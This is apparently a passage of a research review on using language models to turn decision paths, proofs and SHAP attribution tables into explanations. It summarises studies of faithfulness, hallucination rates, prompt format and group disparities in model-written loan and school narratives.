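Producing these explanations slowed the program by at most 15%. The bigger problem is that they are hard to read. The explanation for one heart drug takes more than 20 indented lines, several of which end in "justified above". Such text can be shortened without a language model. *An NLG pipeline for a legal expert system* (2021) groups related s(CASP) statements into single sentences. In the user study in *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), removing irrelevant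 details helped people answer faster, and grouping details made their answers more accurate. In *Template-based Explainable Inference over High-Stakes Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2025), Colombo and Ceri generate templates from the patterns in a set of financial rules. They report that the resulting text is similar in quality to a language model's and is guaranteed to be correct and complete relative to the rules.

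Letting a language model word explanations freely saves experts from writing templates for each new domain, and the result is usually more fluent. In *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 explain short logic programs. Those two models and a third rated the explanations above handmade templates. But for one task, some of the highest-rated explanations contained a critical error, and people had to pick out a correct one.

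Ai and colleagues then ran a trial in which 144 people learned a strategy for finding faults in electrical circuits. Those who read the model's explanations did no better than those who learned from examples alone. The trial did not include the templates, so it can't show whether they teach better than the model's explanations. It suggests, though, that high ratings from language models are a poor guide to whether an explanation helps.

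Rewriting can also introduce errors into a correct proof. Pacheco and colleagues gave DeepSeek R1 the solver's proofs for the number puzzle, and experts rated the correctness of its explanations from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.40 to 4.48 for complex steps but 2.96 to 3.34 for trivial ones. The model tended to overthink the short proofs, and the worked examples in the prompt were more like the complex steps.

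One explanation that the paper prints as an example contains such an error. The proof shows that a certain square must stay unshaded. If it were shaded, the squares beside and below it would have to be unshaded, because shaded squares may not touch. Each of these has the same number as the last square in its row, and a number may not appear twice unshaded in a row, so both of the last squares would have to be shaded. But those two squares touch, so the original square cannot be shaded. The model's conclusion is correct, so a reader who checked only the conclusion would miss the error. One sentence of the explanation states that one of the last squares "must remain unshaded", and the next states that both are shaded.

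In the main *ProofTeller* experiment, annotators rated the faithfulness of short messages based on correct proofs. Messages by four models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 3.67 and 4.44, compared with 4.96 for messages written by people. When asked for the most important steps, most models chose ones close to the conclusion. In the loan letter, that would mean mentioning the debts and leaving out the income. In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), explanations by Llama 3 70B were almost six times as likely to contain hallucinations as those by GPT-4, although both models had the same structures and the same prompt. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but unlike a template, they aren't guaranteed to make none.

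Some systems combine the two methods. *ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) lets users explore formal arguments, such as those in a lawsuit over who owns a baseball. A conventional program works out which conclusions stand, and templates generate the explanations. A language model answers follow-up questions and translates users' suggestions into formal rules. These rules take effect only after they pass an automatic check and the user approves them.

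Before the system displays an answer, it checks that every quotation appears word for word in the source passages. If any does not, the system asks the model to try again, and after a second failure it shows a notice instead. This catches invented quotations, but the model could still misstate a conclusion in its own words. Bowers and colleagues reduce that risk by allowing only models that report every conclusion correctly in repeated tests. The SymGen system uses another compromise, in which the model writes references to data fields and a program replaces them with the actual values.

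### How errors add up

Each step in the pipeline can introduce errors. Suppose a surrogate disagrees with the bank's model in 8% of cases, and the letter misstates the surrogate's path in 5%. The share of explanations with at least one fault is highest when the two faults never occur together, at 8% + 5% = 13%. If the faults are independent, the share is 1 − 0.92 × 0.95, or 12.6%. If the letter misstates the path only in cases where the surrogate disagrees with the model, the share is 8%.

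The bank can deal with differing outputs (the 8%) more easily than with misstated paths (the 5%). It knows both outputs for every applicant, so it can hold back the automatic letter whenever they differ and ask a person to write one. To find the misstated paths, it has to compare each letter with its path.

An average disagreement of 8% can also hide a much higher rate among refusals, the cases that need an explanation. Suppose the bank's model refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and the surrogate would grant loans to 80 of them but agrees with the model about everyone else. The two disagree in 8% of all cases but in 80% of refusals. The bank should therefore measure fidelity separately for refusals.

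Even the 13% covers only these two faults. It counts the surrogate as right whenever its output matches, whatever its reasons.

### Why matching outputs do not prove matching reasons

*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) distinguishes external fidelity, where a surrogate makes the same predictions as the original model, from internal fidelity, where it makes them in the same way. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) notes that a surrogate often has external fidelity without internal fidelity because features are correlated, as income and postcode were for the surrogate that used income in place of postcode.

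Even without such a correlation, two models can give the same output for every possible applicant but for different reasons. Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone who earns less than €30,000 and owes more than €10,000, and that it tests income first. A surrogate applies the same rule but tests debts first. Both models grant a loan to an applicant who earns €40,000 and owes €5,000, and both do so after one test. The bank's model stops because the income is high enough, and the surrogate stops because the debts are low enough. A letter based on the surrogate would give the low debts as the reason, although the bank's model never tested them.

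Either fact is enough for approval under the rule, so the letter describes the bank's policy correctly. Its only error is about how the model reached this decision. That may not matter to the applicant, but it would matter to an auditor who wanted to know which data the model used.

A common way to check internal fidelity is to compare how the two models rank the features by importance. Rankings calculated from inputs and outputs alone will be identical here, because the two models compute the same function. To tell the models apart, the auditor would need a log of the tests that the bank's model ran.

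## Does showing the model a decision path reduce hallucination?

The most direct test is to have one language model explain the same decisions with and without a path, and count the errors. In the main experiments of this kind, which used simulated rescue agents and small medical and financial datasets, explanations written from a path contained fewer errors. But the path also gave the model information that the other prompts left out, so the improvement may not be due to the path's symbolic form.

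### A rescue agent explained in three ways

In *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) simulated a disaster site with 20 rooms. One agent, an engineer, clears rubble that can hide victims, and another, a medic, treats the victims. Each agent follows a policy, a rule for choosing an action in any situation. The researchers trained a decision tree to imitate the policy, then asked GPT-4 why an agent had made a particular move.

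GPT-4 received either the decision path for the agent's move, five randomly sampled situations with the action the agent took in each, or no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current situation. It wrote 30 explanations under each condition, ten for each of three policies. One policy was efficient, one explored every room before helping anyone, and one, called "fixed", always travelled north. The researchers counted two kinds of hallucination: factual errors, such as reporting rubble in an empty room, and wrong assumptions, such as saying that a medic was heading for a victim it then walked past.

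Explanations based on the decision path had significantly fewer hallucinations than either alternative. For the fixed policy, GPT-4 made more factual errors with five examples than with none. The sample was small, and Zhang and colleagues call the results exploratory.

A longer paper from the same year, *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), gives hallucination rates for each policy and type of situation. They ranged from 0% to 15% with the path and from 12% to 60% with only the current situation. For the fixed policy, the rate was 5% with the path, 57% with sampled moves and 30% with neither. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 makes more cautious claims when it has less information. With neither the path nor sampled moves, its explanations were also less useful, and none recognised that the agent was following a fixed route. Because a model can lower its hallucination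 rate by saying very little, the rate should be reported with a measure of how informative the explanations are.

### When one move fits two strategies

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) added two environments, the video game Pac-Man and a BabyAI grid where an agent has to reach a red ball. It also added three language models, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Starling, none newer than 2023.

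The researchers trained the trees with a method called DAgger. A tree trained only on the original agent's runs may lack examples of the situations that follow its own mistakes. DAgger also collects situations from the tree's runs, labels them with the action the original agent would have taken, and retrains the tree on the larger dataset. The finished trees chose the same action as the original agent 83% to 100% of the time in the rescue environment, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in BabyAI. The system explains an action only when the tree and the agent agree on it, although, as with any surrogate, agreement doesn't prove that they chose it in the same way.

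For the main comparison, GPT-4o ranked the three explanations of each move against a description of the agent's actual goal. The researchers could generate this description automatically because they had programmed the policies. When GPT-4 wrote the explanations for 100 rescue cases, the one based on the decision path ranked as most correct in 50% of cases, the one based on sampled moves in 29%, and the one written with neither in 21%. Path-based explanations also came first in most other settings.

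A human expert also scored GPT-4's explanations in the rescue environment. In the table below, a "rescuer" clears rubble or treats victims as soon as it finds them, and a "searcher" explores every room first. A near goal is one the agent reaches with its next action. The figures for rescuers and searchers are each based on 20 explanations.

| Agent and situation | Named the strategy, with path | With sampled moves | With neither |
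|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer, distant goal | 70% | 75% | 25% |
| Rescuer, near goal | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| Rescuer, ambiguous move | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Searcher, distant goal | 90% | 40% | 20% |
| Searcher, near goal | 100% | 70% | 40% |
| Searcher, ambiguous move | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

A move is ambiguous if both strategies would produce it. For example, an engineer moving east might be heading for rubble or for an unexplored room, and only its next action would show which. The decision path usually shows which strategy the engineer is following, because a searcher's path mostly tests whether rooms have been explored, while a rescuer's tests for rubble.

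Without the path, GPT-4 defaulted to calling the agent a rescuer, which was always wrong when the agent was searching but often right when it was rescuing. Averaged over both strategies, GPT-4 identified the right one in 90% of ambiguous cases with the path, 30% with sampled moves and 35% with neither. This gap is large, but smaller than 90% against 0%. Better wording could not have helped GPT-4 identify the strategy from the current situation alone, which fit both.

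The path did worse than the alternatives in several cases. Sampled moves did slightly better for rescuers with a distant goal. For searchers with a near goal, GPT-4 identified the exact goal in 70% of cases with the path, 95% with sampled moves and 90% with neither. When asked to predict a rescuer's next action after it reached a near goal, GPT-4 was right 40% of the time with the path, 75% with sampled moves and 65% with neither. The path contains the tests behind the current action, which are often no help in predicting the next one. In Pac-Man, GPT-4's explanations were ranked most correct more often without any structure (40%) than with the path (32%).

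The 2025 paper reprints these hand-scored results from *Understanding Your Agent*, so it doesn't replicate them. It also includes an experiment in which people predicted the agent's next move from the explanations.

### Training a small model on decision paths

A decision path can also be used to train a model that won't be given one later. *ReSS* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trains a decision tree on a table of patients or loan applicants and keeps the cases the tree classifies correctly. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, then receives each person's details, the decision path and the correct answer, and writes a step-by-step explanation. Its instructions are to use only features on the path, keep them in order, compare each number with its threshold and explain what the result implies.

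Yi and colleagues then train Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on these explanations. To get more examples, they vary a person's details without changing the result of any test on the path. In the bank's case, they could change an income of €27,000 to €22,000, but not to €35,000. They also sometimes replace the value of a feature that isn't on the path with "unknown". The trained model receives only a new person's details and produces both the explanation and the answer.

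The researchers counted three types of hallucination in the trained model's explanations. On all five datasets, the model never cited a feature missing from the input and never gave a wrong value. It made invalid comparisons, such as stating that €27,000 is above €30,000, in 0.2% to 1.8% of steps. An explanation with several steps is more likely to contain an error than a single step is. For example, if each step had an independent 1.8% chance of an error, about 8.7% of five-step explanations would contain at least one.

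These rates are low, but they don't show that the paths reduced hallucination, because Yi and colleagues report no rates for a model trained without paths. The model also had every value in its prompt, so copying them correctly may have been easy.

The count also compares the text with the person's details, not with the path. If a loan application listed a two-year credit history, a sentence giving that history as the reason for refusal would pass all three checks even if it had nothing to do with the decision. The count doesn't cover bad interpretations either. In an explanation written without a path, GPT-4.1 correctly copied a patient's insulin value of 0 but took it as a possible sign of "severe beta-cell dysfunction", although a missing measurement seems more likely.

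Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, got similar results with another kind of structure. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model to estimate how much taking advanced mathematics courses affects a student's chance of going to college, and to explain each estimate by splitting it into contributions from the student's characteristics. Its explanations passed an automatic audit 98.8% of the time, and none contained an invented quantity. In simulations where the researchers knew the true effects, almost all the remaining error came from the statistical model that had supplied the estimates, and the language model repeated those errors fluently. Training can therefore produce high text faithfulness without improving structure fidelity.

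### Do the cited features matter to the model?

Yi and colleagues also ran two masking tests, which come closer to measuring process faithfulness. To test whether an explanation was sufficient, they replaced one to four features it didn't mention with "unknown" and ran the model again. If accuracy held up, the explanation probably included what the prediction needed. To test whether the explanation was necessary, they masked features it did mention, which should lower accuracy if the prediction depended on them.

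On all five datasets, masking unmentioned features made little difference, while masking mentioned ones caused a large drop that grew with each feature removed. However, the training examples used "unknown" only for features outside the path. The model was therefore trained to ignore the kind of gap that the sufficiency test creates, but had no training on the kind in the necessity test.

An experiment in the paper's appendix avoids this problem by leaving out the altered examples. It also compares path-based explanations with ones GPT-4.1 wrote without paths, after choosing the features that seemed most informative. On the diabetes data, masking mentioned features reduced accuracy much less for the model trained on explanations without paths than for the one trained on path-based explanations. On the Alzheimer's data, masking mentioned features barely reduced the accuracy of the model trained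 without paths, and sometimes reduced it less than masking unmentioned features did.

Part of this difference comes from the length of the explanations. Without paths, the Alzheimer's explanations mentioned 14 of the 25 features on average, so masking four left ten. The trees were four to seven tests deep, so masking four features could remove most of the features a path-based explanation mentioned. But length doesn't explain why masking mentioned features sometimes did less damage than masking unmentioned ones. In those cases, the explanation did a poor job of identifying the features the model relied on.

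The experiment therefore offers some evidence that training on paths makes explanations more process-faithful. The training does this by producing a different model that has learned to predict from fewer features and to name them. The experiment doesn't show that a path would improve an existing model's explanation of a decision it had already made.

### Accuracy is not faithfulness

Yi and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 the path in its prompt, without training it, and measured how often its predictions matched the true outcomes.

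| Dataset | Decision tree | GPT-4.1 with reasoning | GPT-4.1 with reasoning and path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home loans | 78.5% | 80.6% | 80.1% |
| Diabetes | 76.6% | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| Credit risk | 72.4% | 57.3% | 60.3% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 73.1% | 62.1% | 70.2% |
| Loan default | 77.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |

Showing GPT-4.1 the decision path raised its accuracy on three datasets and lowered it on two, and only the Alzheimer's gain was large. Yi and colleagues conclude that paths don't work as raw prompts and that a model has to learn from them in training. This may be true for prediction, but the experiment didn't measure whether the path made GPT-4.1's explanations more faithful.

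Following the tree can even conflict with being correct. The diabetes tree is wrong in about 23% of cases, so a model that followed it perfectly would be wrong in the same cases. In one of the paper's examples, the tree classifies a 23-year-old patient with high blood sugar, severe obesity and high blood pressure as non-diabetic. The trained model goes through the same tests in the same order but correctly concludes that she has diabetes.

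This is a better diagnosis than the tree's, but it would be a bad explanation of the tree's decision. If the bank's tree refused a loan, a letter that went through the tree's tests and then announced an approval would not be faithful. The trained model, however, makes its own decision, so its explanation has to account for that decision rather than the tree's.

### Was it the form or the information?

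The prompts printed in the 2025 paper differ in at least four ways, so the symbolic structure may not be the reason GPT-4 seems to explain better in the rescue experiments.

- The path told GPT-4 which features the tree had tested. The other prompts did not.
- The path left out most of the current situation, so there was less irrelevant material to misuse.
- The path arrived as short English statements such as "room (3, 4) contains rubble", while the other prompts described each room as a row of ones and zeros. Zhang and colleagues did this to save space.
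- The path prompt warned that the agent might not be acting optimally. The other two rescue prompts contained no such warning, although GPT-4's main mistake was to assume a sensible rescuer.

So the path was the prompt that looked least symbolic. If form did play a part, plain English may have helped, or the arrays may have hurt. In Pac-Man, all three prompts included the warning about suboptimal play, and the alternatives used readable labels such as "food_south:True". Pac-Man was also where GPT-4's path-based explanations lost their lead in correctness. This is only one model in one game, but it fits the idea that the other differences contributed to the path's advantage.

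Zhang and colleagues changed the formatting of their prompts in two ways, and the path still came first in most rankings. This shows that the result doesn't depend on one exact layout. It doesn't show whether the path came first because of its form or its information, since the path still contained information that the alternatives lacked.

A proper control would vary the two independently. For the bank's letter, this requires four prompts with identical instructions:

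| Information in the prompt | As a record with labelled fields | As an ordinary paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| The two tests on the path | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| The whole application, without the path | Prompt C | Prompt D |

If prompts A and B lead to equally faithful letters, and both do better than C and D, the information explains the gain. If A does better than B, and C better than D, form matters too. A fifth prompt containing another applicant's path could test whether a neat but irrelevant record helps.

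Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yi and colleagues ran this control. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) applies the same idea to output format, comparing prompts that require a JSON or XML answer with a prose prompt that asks for the same parts in similar detail but requires no particular syntax. Several other studies have varied the form of the input but not its content, though for tasks other than explaining decisions.

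In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, facts about an invented universe as Markdown, plain text, prose or a table. No format was consistently best. The models recalled facts almost perfectly until the text reached roughly 64,000 to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), far longer than any decision path. When asked about 5,760 facts that the text didn't contain, they never made one up. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026), four of five models showed no significant difference between a table and prose across 60 scenarios. The fifth, GPT-4o, scored 0.76 with prose and 0.60 with the table.

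*From Procedural Skills to Strategy Genes* (2026) gave two models a compact record of past experience to help them with new tasks, and the record's form did matter. The average score was 54.0% with the structured record, 50.5% with the same content as prose and 51.0% with no record. But only the weaker model did better with the structured record than with none. The stronger one scored 59.9% with the structured record and 60.1% with no record.

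*Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) studies the task closest to writing an explanation, in which a model drafts answers for business bids from a file of notes. When the researchers converted the notes from prose to nested XML, the number of drafts that passed a check for answering the question fell from 23 to 15 out of 31. The model also began more sentences with the organisation requesting the bid, apparently because the XML made it more prominent. The researchers conclude that structure helps a model find things in a text but can make it harder to write from that text. The sample is small, but the result is a reason not to assume that a bank should paste raw JSON into its prompt.

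None of this settles the question for explanations, but information looks like the better candidate. Yi and colleagues in effect argue for it when they motivate their method with an answer that depends on only half of a long list of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten that matter. A model would need an enormous number of examples to find the right ten, but the task becomes far easier once someone names them, which a plain sentence could do as well as a decision path.

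Their experiment with anonymous features supports this. They replaced names such as "glucose" with "Feature B" and told GPT-4.1 to follow the path without adding any medical or financial meaning. Models trained on these explanations were about as accurate as the decision tree, but less accurate than models trained on the normal explanations. The path alone conveyed the tree's predictive information, and the rest of the gain came from GPT-4.1's general knowledge. That knowledge improves prediction, but it's also a source of claims that the path doesn't support.

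If only the information in the path matters, the bank can describe the path in a paragraph without making the letter worse. It still needs the tree to determine which facts to include, and the original record to check the letter against. Leaving the model to find the reasons itself is riskier. In *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (2025), language models that had to find the reasons for a robot's decisions were less accurate on average, and much slower, than a program that computed them from the robot's decision structure. The models had to do the whole task in one large prompt, so a better-designed system might narrow the gap.

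### When the path omits a reason

The sampled-move condition in the rescue experiments is also out of date. In 2023, GPT-4's prompt had room for only five examples. At 440 tokens each, a current model with a million-token limit could fit more than 2,000 examples and might well infer the agent's strategy from them. Current models can also read a complete set of rules, so they don't need a program to select one path.

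In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) tested 20 models in this situation, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each model saw a request, the rules and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences. The rules came from seven systems, including US food assistance, public housing and student aid. Depending on the model, 74% to 97% of explanations gave a reason that had triggered the refusal.

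Explanations often gave a correct reason for a decision but left out another that would have led to the same decision on its own. One family applied for public housing with assets above the limit and a home they could live in, and either fact alone ruled them out. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, mentioned only the assets. That reason is correct, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, the home would still disqualify them. In 37% of the 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason, no change to the cited facts could have reversed the decision.

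The strongest models did much better. In cases with several possible reasons, explanations from the five commercial models cited enough to reverse the decision 92% to 99% of the time. Four open models did so 40% to 77% of the time when they answered directly, and 89% to 99% when they reasoned first. But when a refusal had four or more independent reasons, the rate fell below 80% in six of the nine sets of results from reasoning or commercial models.

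A decision path can also omit reasons before the language model writes anything, much as the s(CASP) proof trees left out every reason after the first. If a tree ends in a refusal as soon as the family's assets are too high, it never tests whether they own a home. To write a more useful letter, the model would need every rule that independently blocks the application, and an instruction to include them all. Arunkumar V found that asking for every rule helped all the open models that had room to improve.

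## How accurately do models describe a table of feature attributions?

A random forest follows a separate decision path through each of its trees, often hundreds, so no single path explains the result. A lender that uses one usually explains its decisions with feature attributions instead, most often SHAP values. A language model then turns the table of attributions into a narrative for the person affected. Researchers can score the narrative's accuracy by comparing it with the table.

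### How SHAP divides up a prediction

SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. The features are the players, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output.

The bank's small tree illustrates the calculation. Suppose 40% of applicants earn less than €30,000, half owe more than €10,000, and the two facts are independent. The tree then refuses 20% of applicants, which is the chance of refusal before anything is known about a particular applicant. Learning that the applicant earns €27,000 raises the chance to 50%, and then learning about the debts of €14,000 raises it to 100%. In the other order, the debts raise it to 40% and the income raises it to 100%. Each feature's SHAP value is the average increase it produces over the two orders.

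| Order of learning the facts | Income adds | Debts add |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Debts first | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.80, the difference between 20% and 100%. Credit history gets 0 because the tree doesn't use it, and a feature that made refusal less likely would get a negative value. Features are ranked by absolute value, so income comes first. But a refusal requires both conditions, and income ranks higher only because low incomes are rarer than high debts among the bank's applicants. With different applicants, the order could reverse under the same rule.

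### Three scores for a narrative

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed a scoring method that later studies adopted. Value accuracy is the share of stated feature values that match the table. Sign accuracy is the share of features that the narrative describes as pushing in the right direction. Rank accuracy is the share of features that it puts in the right place in the order of importance. All three use the same formula:

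accuracy = correct items ÷ (n − missing items)

Here n is the number of features scored, and a value is missing if the narrative doesn't give it. Suppose a table lists an income of €27,000, debts of €14,000 and a credit history of two years. The narrative gives the income correctly, puts the debts at €16,000 and calls the credit history "short" without a number. One of the three values is missing and one of the other two is correct, so value accuracy is 1 ÷ (3 − 1) = 1/2. He and Martens count a missing value as correct, which would give the same narrative 2/3, so scores from different studies aren't always comparable.

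Rank accuracy is a harsh measure because one swap puts two features in the wrong place, so a letter that swaps two of three features scores only 1/3. A wrong sign is usually worse for the reader, since it presents a strength as a weakness or the reverse.

To automate the scoring, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a second language model, GPT-4o, read each narrative and record the rank, sign and value it found for every feature. GPT-4o received descriptions of the features but not the SHAP table, so it couldn't copy the right answers. An ordinary program then compared GPT-4o's records with the table. In a small validation test, the method flagged all 60 narratives written from scrambled tables and wrongly flagged 1 of 53 correct ones.

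The extractor also recorded the narrative's assumptions about why each feature mattered. In a narrative about a football award, for example, one assumption might be that judges dislike aggressive play. A SHAP table can't confirm this, because it shows how far a feature pushed the prediction but not why. The researchers tried to score assumptions by perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns a sentence lower probability. When they made 47 assumptions less reasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But it didn't reliably rise for narratives based on false tables, perhaps because the models had worded them plausibly. A narrative can therefore score 100% on values, signs and ranks and still contain invented reasoning.

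### What happens when the table is absurd?

The four models that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested, all from 2024, described normal tables well. They got 96% to nearly 100% of attribution signs right, compared with about 97% for people who wrote narratives from the same tables. With a shorter prompt that contained the same data but less detailed instructions, the models' sign accuracy fell to between 77% and 92%.

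The researchers then reversed the order of importance in each table and flipped every sign before giving it to the models, but still scored the narratives against the original table. Given the models' normal error rate, at most about 4% of the signs in the narratives should have matched the original. Between 15% and 31% did, depending on the model, because the models had changed some signs back. In the student data, this happened most with the number of classes a student had failed. The altered table might show that past failures helped a student's chances, but the narrative would present them as a disadvantage.

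This is good evidence that the models' expectations cause sign errors, because carelessness alone should produce about as many errors with a normal table as with a reversed one. The prompt may have added to the errors by asking the models to suggest why each feature had its effect, which is hard when the effect makes no sense.

The corrections moved the text closer to the true table, but the models had no information showing that the researchers had altered the table they were given. If a bank's model had learned that missed payments make an applicant safer, a "corrected" narrative would hide that fault even though the SHAP table showed it correctly.

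### Five models explain 400 refusals

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, a November 2026 study from the University of Antwerp, found the same tendency with unaltered tables. Its four datasets cover German loan applications from the 1970s, employees in Saudi Arabia, pupils at two Portuguese schools and American law students. The researchers trained a random forest on each and sampled 100 people for whom it predicted a bad outcome. Each prediction led to a decision, hypothetical in most cases, to refuse a loan, deny a promotion, require remedial classes or reject a law school applicant.

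Five language models then explained each decision in at most 250 words. The prompt included the person's full profile, the averages among people with a favourable prediction, the three features with the largest SHAP values, and an explanation of what a positive or negative SHAP value meant.

| Model | Value accuracy | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Sign accuracy, German loans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
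| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

All five models copied values well, but they differed in how often they got the signs right, where random guessing would score 50%. The scores are averages over single features, while each person receives a letter covering three. If errors were independent, about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's letters would contain at least one wrong sign, compared with about 64% of GPT-4o mini's.

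In 86% of the sign errors, the narrative presented a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two smallest models did this with 51% to 59% of favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 3%. The German loan data was the hardest, mainly because three favourable entries sound bad: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so in 80% to 94% of cases. In one letter, Claude told an applicant that the "critical" history had slightly helped, and pointed out that over 40% of approved borrowers had the same label.

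### Expectations and invented reasons

Both causes of such errors, expectations that override the table and reasons invented to fit the outcome, appear in the faulty narratives that the Antwerp researchers read. Among the Saudi employees, having one to five years of work experience was favourable in every case. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, claiming that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The random forest had not used the feature that way, though the belief is sensible for employees in general.

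Some narratives for the Portuguese pupils contained invented reasons. For a third of these pupils, all three listed features lowered the predicted risk of failing, but the pupils still had to take remedial classes because the researchers had set the cut-off at a predicted risk of only 10%. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large described some of these pupils' strengths as problems, telling pupils who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

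GPT-4o mini wrongly told employees that they had few outside job offers. It had replaced their own answers with the most common answer among employees with a favourable prediction. It then suggested that the supposed lack of offers showed "a lack of confidence in your current role".

The pupils' tables were correct, but the three features in them contained no reason for the decision, even though the model had to name the features that drove it. Because the prompt also included the 10% cut-off, the letter could still have explained honestly that the pupil's risk was low but the school would act on even a low risk. A developer could request this explanation whenever none of the listed features counts against the person. Listing more features might also help. *NEURON* (2026) presents a clinical system whose narratives covered about 94% of the total SHAP attribution.

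The Antwerp study covered only adverse decisions, so it's hard to tell how much each mechanism contributed. Either an expectation about experience or the need to justify a refusal could lead a model to call a short work history a weakness. If the same models explained favourable decisions, an expectation about a feature should produce the same error, while the need to justify the outcome should lead them to present weaknesses as strengths. The reversed tables in the 2024 experiment are better evidence for the role of expectations, because half of those cases came from people with good outcomes.

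### Which groups get the worse explanations?

The Antwerp researchers also looked for differences between social groups. Their random forests did not use protected attributes, such as sex, age, race and health, but these might still appear in the profile given to a language model. They therefore generated narratives with the real attributes in the prompt, without them, and with one attribute changed. Relabelling a woman as a man, for example, helps show whether a difference between narratives about women and men comes from the label or from the rest of the profile.

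Faithfulness differed significantly between groups in 19 cases, none of them involving Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1. In the weaker models, the errors depended mainly on feature values that were more common in some groups. For example, 53% of the women in the Saudi sample had one to five years of experience, compared with 26% of the men, so GPT-4o mini's error about experience affected women more often. The model got the sign of the most important feature right for 37% of women and 70% of men.

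The gap between age groups was similar, at 34% for employees aged 21 to 30 and 67% for older ones. Relabelling the younger employees as older left their figure almost unchanged, at 32%, so the label wasn't the cause. Hiding protected attributes doesn't remove this kind of disparity, and in GPT-4o mini it lowered value accuracy for women from 95.6% to 84.2%, as the model invented more job-offer answers. Using a more faithful model does remove the disparity, because it makes too few errors for a gap to appear.

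Better models did not remove the differences in what the narratives covered. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accounted for 17 of the 34 significant differences. In the law school data, 38% of its narratives for non-white applicants had an added statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% for white applicants. When the researchers relabelled the non-white applicants as white, their rate fell from 38% to 10%.

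The statement is true, but it takes up space in a 250-word letter. Letters for non-white applicants mentioned 28.0% of the features outside the top three when race wasn't in the prompt and 14.7% when it was. There were only three such features, so the drop was from about 0.8 to 0.4 extra features per letter. The loss is small for any one applicant, but it fell mainly on non-white applicants.

GPT-4o mini made a more harmful addition, mentioning health in 28% of narratives for pupils in poor health and 2% for those in good health. In nearly half of these mentions, it wrongly claimed that health affected the outcome, although it had been told in the prompt that the predictive model had not used health.

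The researchers also compared tone by counting positive and negative words, on a scale from −1 to 1. GPT-4.1's descriptions scored 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and relabelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. Withholding the protected attributes removed this gap and most of the differences in coverage. The few that remained came from the profiles themselves, and some are defensible. For example, the models tended to mention good grades, and women applying to law school had above-average grades more often than men did.

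Only the two most expensive models showed no significant differences between groups, and only when protected attributes were withheld. Their narratives might still treat groups differently, since most comparisons involved groups of around 50 people and could have missed small gaps. A bank that protects customers' data by running a small model on its own computers will probably send those customers less accurate explanations.

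### Can a system find and fix its own errors?

If a program can detect a wrong sign, it can also send the narrative back for correction. He and Martens tested such a loop in March 2026 on 100 narratives based on tables of four features. They used the least accurate of four attempts by an older DeepSeek model, which left plenty of room for improvement.

After the extraction and comparison, the simplest version lists only the features with errors and the type of each error, not the correct answer. The language model that did the extraction then revises the text using this list and the original table. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the number of unfaithful narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100%, and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%.

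He and Martens also tried giving the writer exact corrections, such as changing an influence from positive to negative. In another version, they added a reviewer that looked for awkward transitions and other style problems.

| Model | Unfaithful after two revisions: error report only | With exact corrections | With exact corrections and a style reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 8 | 25 |
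| GPT-5 | 6 | 10 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 14 | 7 | 24 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 5 | 41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 12 | 35 |

Exact corrections helped the three weaker models, which often failed to work out the right change from an error report alone. The style reviewer undid most of the gains. It suggested grouping similar features, which broke the order of importance, and sometimes recommended reversing an effect to match common sense. A smoother narrative can therefore be less faithful, so a developer should compare it with the table after all style edits are done.

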